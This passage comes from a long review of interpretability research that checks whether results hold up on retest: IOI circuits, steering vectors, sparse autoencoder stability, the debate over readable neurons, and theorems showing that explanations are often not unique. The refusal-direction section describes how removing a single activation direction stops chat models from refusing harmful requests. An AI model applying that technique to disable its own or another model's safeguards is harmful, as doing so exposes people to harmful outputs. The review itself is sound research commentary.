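Researchers trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They then reduced the vectors that determine one attention head's attention weights to four dimensions. On bracket patterns seen in training, the compressed model made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model's predictions often differed from it.

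A simplified model can also overestimate how well the original performs. When Friedman and colleagues forced the head to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the predictions matched the original's except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate.

Models trained on Java code gave similar results. Simplifying their attention heads caused more disagreement with the original models on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was predicting a word that had already appeared. Simplifying a single head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature can account for little of the variation in familiar data and still matter a lot in new data. Their models were small, so the gaps may differ in size in larger models.

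### The IOI circuit with both names repeated

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object by discarding the name that occurs twice. Adding "Mary was happy" to the example sentence, just before "John gave a drink to", makes both names occur twice, so this procedure should fail. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried such sentences, and others in which "Mary" occurs three times, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

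| Sentences | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time when "Mary" occurred twice. The circuit did even better, but only because of how the researchers tested it. In the original sentences, the heads that detect repetition needed input only from the second "John", so the circuit includes only that path. The test replaces every other path with an average, so these heads don't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

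Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of its components. When they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped. But a faithfulness of 259% means that the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour. The re-test therefore supports the list of heads but limits the proposed procedure to sentences in which only one name is repeated.

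The model may process even the original sentences in different ways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the sentence's wording instead.

One of GPT-2's name movers, for example, responds to different signals depending on which name comes first. When "John" comes first, earlier heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When "Mary" comes first, the mark doesn't help, and the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions of the signals suggestive because a language model wrote them. The descriptions fit the earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that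 the circuit's faithfulness depends on the order of the names.

### Steering vectors that backfire

Researchers usually report the average effect of a steering vector. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference between the desired answer and the other one by 3 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = +1.4

which looks like success, although the vector backfires on two questions in five.

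Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affected individual questions. They made vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, covering traits such as sycophancy, and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. In several datasets, steering pushed the model away from the desired answer on almost half of the questions. The effect often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when computing the vectors.

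They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that had worked well without these instructions mostly still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors transferred better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

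Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on the same Llama model with 36 datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. A steering vector is an average of many differences between pairs of activations. They found that steering works better and backfires less often when these differences point in similar directions, so a researcher can check for likely problems before steering.

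The effect of steering can vary as much between models as between questions. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Earlier papers had tried these methods on only a few models each. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Together, these results narrow the claim that steering vectors control a trait. The vectors shift the average for many traits, but a good average on one model is weak evidence that they will work on a particular question or on another model.

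### SAEs trained more than once

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a pair as shared if both comparisons picked the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

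SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more SAEs increased the proportion of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many unshared latents had good descriptions, so an ordinary SAE probably misses many interpretable features.

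The share also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs trained with the penalty on coefficients. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap with that type than with TopK SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. A shared seed can also create false agreement. Google DeepMind used one seed for its whole public collection of Gemma SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose warn that this may explain why another group matched latents so well between neighbouring layers.

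The latents an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model. As Lin and Liu recount, about a third of the larger SAE's latents were missing from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents, and many of these latents split into simpler parts. One latent for "Einstein" split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany".

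Lin and Liu go too far in inferring that the choice of dictionary is arbitrary and that researchers can't justify attributing behaviour to single latents. The latents missing from a smaller dictionary show that it is incomplete, not that its contents are arbitrary, since a smaller dictionary has to leave something out. The "Einstein" result is better evidence against treating latents as the smallest units of meaning. Steering or ablating a latent can have a real effect even if the latent comes from one of several possible ways to divide up the activations.

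### What the unstable latents have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent recurred. Most latents recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though this test compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same latent in another run.

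Removing some of the stable latents did much more damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable latents because those are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs often represent the same region of the activations with different directions. For example, one SAE might represent a plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reach any point in the plane using two positive coefficients. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the latents would count as shared.

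In line with this idea, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their directions worked about as well on another. However, the region takes up around 60% of the available dimensions by the paper's measure, and two random regions of that size would also overlap a good deal. The result narrows the claim about SAEs. The most important latents usually recur, but a researcher who wants to interpret a particular latent has to check that it is one of them.

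More training data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with ones trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of latents shared with the larger run on Gemma-2-2B, measured by the strict test Paulo and Belrose used.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
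| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to that of the larger run even at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is almost no evidence that the latents will recur. The percentages are harder to interpret, because Paulo and Belrose found only 30–42% overlap between fully trained TopK SAEs, so 29% may not be far below the maximum. Two of the paper's three example pairs also have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. That would inflate the overlap.

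Two latents with similar directions may also have different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect when ablated, as well as how many have similar directions.

### The refusal direction

Some findings do recur across many models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a steering vector from harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones.

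Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find several such directions in the same model. They also found cones, which are sets of directions whose positive combinations all control refusal. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so the researchers used a stricter test of independence, which several directions passed.

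This is compatible with the first result, because removing one direction can stop refusals even when others remain. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is above 1.5, where a and b are its activations along two perpendicular directions. Harmful requests give a = b = 1 and harmless ones give a = b = 0. Setting either a or b to zero on a harmful request lowers the total to 1, so the model complies. Adding 2 to either on a harmless request raises the total to 2, so the model refuses.

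The claim that the original direction controls refusal therefore still holds, as do the results of the experiments on all 13 models. Wollschläger and colleagues narrowed the claim by showing that other directions control refusal too. Their result doesn't show how many mechanisms there are, because two directions can control refusal even when the model computes the decision as one sum, as it does in the example.

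### When a finding should carry over

Arditi and colleagues computed a new direction for every model, so what carried over was the recipe and its effect, not the direction itself. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Sean Trott distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

- Functional: it does the same job.
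- Developmental: it appears at a similar point in training.
- Positional: it sits in a similar place, such as the same layer or the same relative depth.
- Relational: it interacts with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: it corresponds to a similar structure in the model's weights.

The refusal experiments are evidence only of functional correspondence. The name mover that Franco and colleagues studied does the same job in both kinds of sentence but receives different signals, so even within one model, functional correspondence doesn't guarantee relational correspondence.

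Trott tested part of this scheme on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with several seeds. The heads developed very similarly across seeds, but their positions were less consistent. In larger models, they appeared earlier and became stronger. These results give some reason to expect such heads in a new Pythia model, but little reason to look for them in one particular layer.

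Trott argues that researchers should justify extending a finding to other models by knowing which design choices, such as size or architecture, produce which mechanisms. The Pythia results begin to show this for one of the simplest kinds of attention head in one family of small models. Finding the refusal direction in 13 chat models makes it likely that a fourteenth has one too, but nobody has shown which features of a model's design or training produce it, so researchers still have to test each new model.

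## Whether single neurons can be read

Most of the findings described so far were optimistic, and re-tests weakened them. The pessimistic view that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be interpreted was a main reason for building SAEs. In 2026 several groups challenged this view, including one that had helped establish it.

### The evidence against neurons

The classic examples come from InceptionV1, a Google image network from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They interpreted this as superposition. In their account, the network had too few neurons to give every feature its own, so it stored the car signal in the dog neurons, and later neurons would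 recover it.

Such packing lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron can represent at most 1,000 concepts. If each concept used a pair of neurons instead, there would be 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2).

Two projects in 2023 measured how interpretable single neurons were. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) scored neurons from a one-layer language model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, and about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable by its most generous measure.

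If networks pack concepts arbitrarily, there is almost no point in studying which concepts share a neuron until researchers have unpacked the activations, which SAEs were meant to do. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes superposition as the field's most important open problem a year earlier. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still took widespread polysemanticity as its starting point.

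The inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition was always weak. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the network has no more features than neurons.

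Some neurons had also looked readable. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found many neurons in the early layers that each detect one token or short phrase. But in some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had another reason to prefer SAE latents, which was that circuits built from them were smaller. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced much of this advantage to an unsuitable baseline. An MLP's output is

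a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the individual numbers in this output, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs by replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The model has about 459,000 neurons at every token. In a second task, which asks for the capital of the state that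 contains a given city, the researchers found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying the state from the city. Steering these neurons changed the answer.

These results overturn the claim that circuits of neurons must be large. They don't show that single neurons can be read, because each of the 200 neurons could play quite different roles in other sentences.

### The "already clean" essay

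In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the canonical examples. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. In the example of the car and the dogs, he reports that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

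The Chinese technology site Leiphone summarised his new readings in *Overturning Everything!* (雷峰网, 2026). The "dog" neurons respond to left-right symmetrical objects that face the camera, and later circuits for both dogs and cars use this signal. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including fox faces and jets of water, and round shapes push its activation the other way. Synthetic images, which a program adjusts until the neuron responds as strongly as possible, had helped mislead researchers. The network's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so these images tended to take on animal features.

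Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features, keeping its size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had made sense when he first studied the network, but after retraining he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Leiphone describes another experiment in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The ten neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. If superposition were the response to a lack of space, the neurons should have combined unrelated features instead.

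This experiment is better evidence than a reinterpretation of a previously studied neuron, because it could have had the opposite result. But superposition is most useful for features that rarely occur together, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. The theory makes a clearer prediction about features for rare objects in later layers.

### Poles and offshoots

For language models, Cammarata's main figure counts poles instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

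a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the MLP, g and u are learned weights, and SiLU acts as a gate whose output is near zero when its input is well below zero. The second term can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. A positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's vector w to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. These two signs are called the neuron's poles.

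Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. The share of neurons with one main job at each pole would be lower. It would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if a neuron's two poles were independent, and the two jobs could still differ.

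He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Leiphone's example, a neuron that detects rapeseed flowers starts responding to other yellow things, then to round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

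Superposition also predicts neurons that respond to things as different as rapeseed and broccoli. The disagreement is over whether the network combined them arbitrarily or through a series of related steps. Watching a neuron during training can test this, and Cammarata reports that his account, the one based on related steps, held up wherever he looked. Examining only the finished neuron gives much weaker evidence, since a determined observer can connect almost any two things in four steps. A chain from rapeseed to broccoli may also be little better than an arbitrary pairing for predicting when the neuron will fire.

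### Tests of the new claim

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of the model's layers contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

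The researchers then traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activity into modes by the role it played. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron responded to Colorado but had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron from their own experiments, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

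- Detection: a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Simulation: a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token where it fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair.
- Synthesis: a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

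The simulation test is the most informative, because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. Detection is easier, since a judge who knows only that a neuron responds to Colorado can pick out a passage about Denver from random text, even if the description leaves out the tornadoes. All three scores should also be compared with those for random directions, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions yielded patterns as often as BERT's neurons did. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the headline scores are absolute figures, not margins over that kind of baseline.

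*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, partly supports the view that single neurons can be read. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases. An automatic description of its inputs didn't mention "John".

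Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so someone could make sense of each one but would have to read many.

### The count on 23 models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post from 28 November 2026, took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six used experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token.

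In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
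| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The open model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept all the neurons in another expert, which handles every token. With that expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai could stay within the same budget while keeping 12%.

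The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from the grouping. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

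The post's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Sparsity is one of the three properties that Tigges and colleagues claim, and the post didn't test whether people can read the neurons. The figures also don't conflict with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "is" and "are" takes far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions on ordinary text. The figures do show that readable neurons would be far from enough to make a model readable, because nobody could follow 286,000 of them for each token, even with a perfect description of every one.

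### The reception

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions one researcher who called the essay the year's most important AI paper and three who had objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it misleads the public about the state of the field, and estimated that less than 0.01% of the leading models' internals is understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

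Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata's is about labeling what activates a neuron, while Hilton's is about coverage of the whole model. Potts's objection was stronger in October, before the companion paper supplied experiments, though only on a single model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He has conceded that some people took it too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

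In a forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on. Safety researchers want to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. This concern is worth taking seriously because neuron 221 in BERT seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text.

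Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This doesn't mean Goodfire tailored the result to please buyers. The host of an earlier interview, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, credited Goodfire's founder with having disentangled superposition, so the company had been promoting the view that Cammarata now rejects.

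### Weaknesses the two claims share

Both the old claim and the new one depend heavily on the tools available at the time. Cammarata says that weak tools made neurons look incoherent in 2019 and 2023. Better tools could be revealing order that was always there, but a more capable language model is also better at producing a theme that connects unrelated texts. Comparing neurons with random directions would help distinguish these possibilities.

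The definition of "one job" matters just as much. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activations, and that descriptions are most accurate there. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how weak an activation he includes. One neuron responds to the Titanic at full strength, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its "unrelated jobs" turned out to be cases where "boat" was the next word, which his tool had missed because it checked only earlier text. The correction is reasonable, but rechecking only the cases that seem unrelated can only raise the share of neurons that appear to have one job.

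Each side also generalised from few models. *Towards Monosemanticity* used a single layer with 512 neurons, and OpenAI's project used GPT-2. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but the detailed tests cover one model. Individual neurons may also not reappear when a model is retrained, since *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that only 1–5% of them recur across five random seeds.

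The raters were rarely independent. Anthropic's team scored its own neurons while presenting SAEs as the alternative, Cammarata worked on both the 1.7% and 90% results, and Goodfire's agents and judge models produced the scores in the companion paper. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the 1.7% counts neurons in GPT-2 by how well descriptions predict their activations, while the 90% counts poles in Qwen3-32B by how many functions they seem to have.

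The old claim that neurons are unreadable therefore doesn't hold in general, and the car-and-dog circuit is no longer good evidence for superposition. The new claim's figure of 90% is still unconfirmed, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it. The study would be convincing only if the raters didn't know whether they were looking at a neuron or a random direction, and if the researchers defined what counts as one job before anyone saw the texts.

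## Mathematical results on whether an explanation is unique

Researchers have repeatedly found two high-scoring explanations for the same network. In the group-operation networks, the two turned out to be compatible, but incompatible explanations can also score equally well. Mathematical work since 2022 shows that such ties are common under the field's usual tests. Some revisions were therefore to be expected even if nobody made a mistake, because a second team searching differently could easily find another explanation that scored as well.

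### Two paths to one output

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the tests. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how identifiability can fail in a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

Suppose a researcher tests whether a circuit is sufficient by setting everything outside it to zero. With B at zero, Y equals A, which equals X, so the circuit {A} passes. The circuits {B} and {A, B} also pass. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but doesn't distinguish {A} from {B}, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

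Further interventions identify a single circuit in this example. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. Adding tests cannot increase the number of explanations that pass every test. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

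### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first searched for circuits and then interpreted them. Of all the possible circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each one, the researchers looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

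They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The test was interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A researcher patches an internal value from one input into a run on another, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree. IIA is the share of cases in which they do. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms:

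- At least one input is 1, and not both.
- The first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

Both achieved a perfect IIA, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

Some of the counts exaggerate the disagreement. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found that four fitted, in 12 ways. All four amount to "at least one, and not both". Two are the same formula by a standard rule of logic, with 0 and 1 swapped in the labels, and the other two only add a redundant step. But the two algorithms in the main example compute different intermediate values, so they do conflict, despite the perfect scores.

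The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median went from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The number fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four. This gives some hope that language models, which learn many tasks, have fewer explanations, but evidence from larger networks so far suggests the problem persists.

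*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some different ones must produce almost the same output, and a small difference in output doesn't change the answer if that answer leads by a clear margin. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

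In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 selected neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the first step alone usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the final answer, "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer but only 4 of the other 13, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Part of the effect came from disrupting the model's processing, since copying activations from unrelated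 questions also weakened the right answer.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

IIA comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network. The algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with an invertible function called the alignment map. They change one of the transformed values, apply the inverse map, and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method in the dispute over subspace patching, searches for a linear alignment map.

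The theory itself doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
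4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variable itself. When the researcher changes that variable, the reverse map can return activations that produce the answer the algorithm would give. The network then contributes little more than a record of the input and a way to produce outputs. The assumptions are plausible for language models, although the third can fail in theory.

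The theorem doesn't cover networks with random weights because they don't solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The alignment map was an invertible neural network.

With an eight-layer map, the largest model reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before the first step, although it began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The two smallest models never learned the task, but they also matched the algorithm perfectly with random weights. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly along with the model's.

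In a second task, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the relevant variables had seemed easier to find in the network's early layers than in its third. This difference vanished with nonlinear maps, so the earlier finding depended on the kind of map. However, one algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

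### Attribution scores

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues had already proved a related result for methods that score how much each input feature contributed to an output. The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black image. It is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over combinations of the others, have both properties.

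A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(baseline). Take x = 1, a baseline of 0, and two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so both give the feature a score of 1. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so nobody can tell from the score whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

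The theorem extends this to many features and to any question about the model's behaviour near the input. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend there, as neural networks are. Any rule for reading the scores then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. A rule that detects at least 90% of falling models in the worst case will correctly classify at most 10% of rising ones in the worst case.

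Attribution methods might work better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on networks trained on eight standard datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

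A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features rise and fall together. The proof, checked in Lean, relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places non-uniqueness among four kinds of failure. The examples below come from episodes described earlier.

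| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, seed or settings | A circuit finder that drops a borderline connection in some samples |
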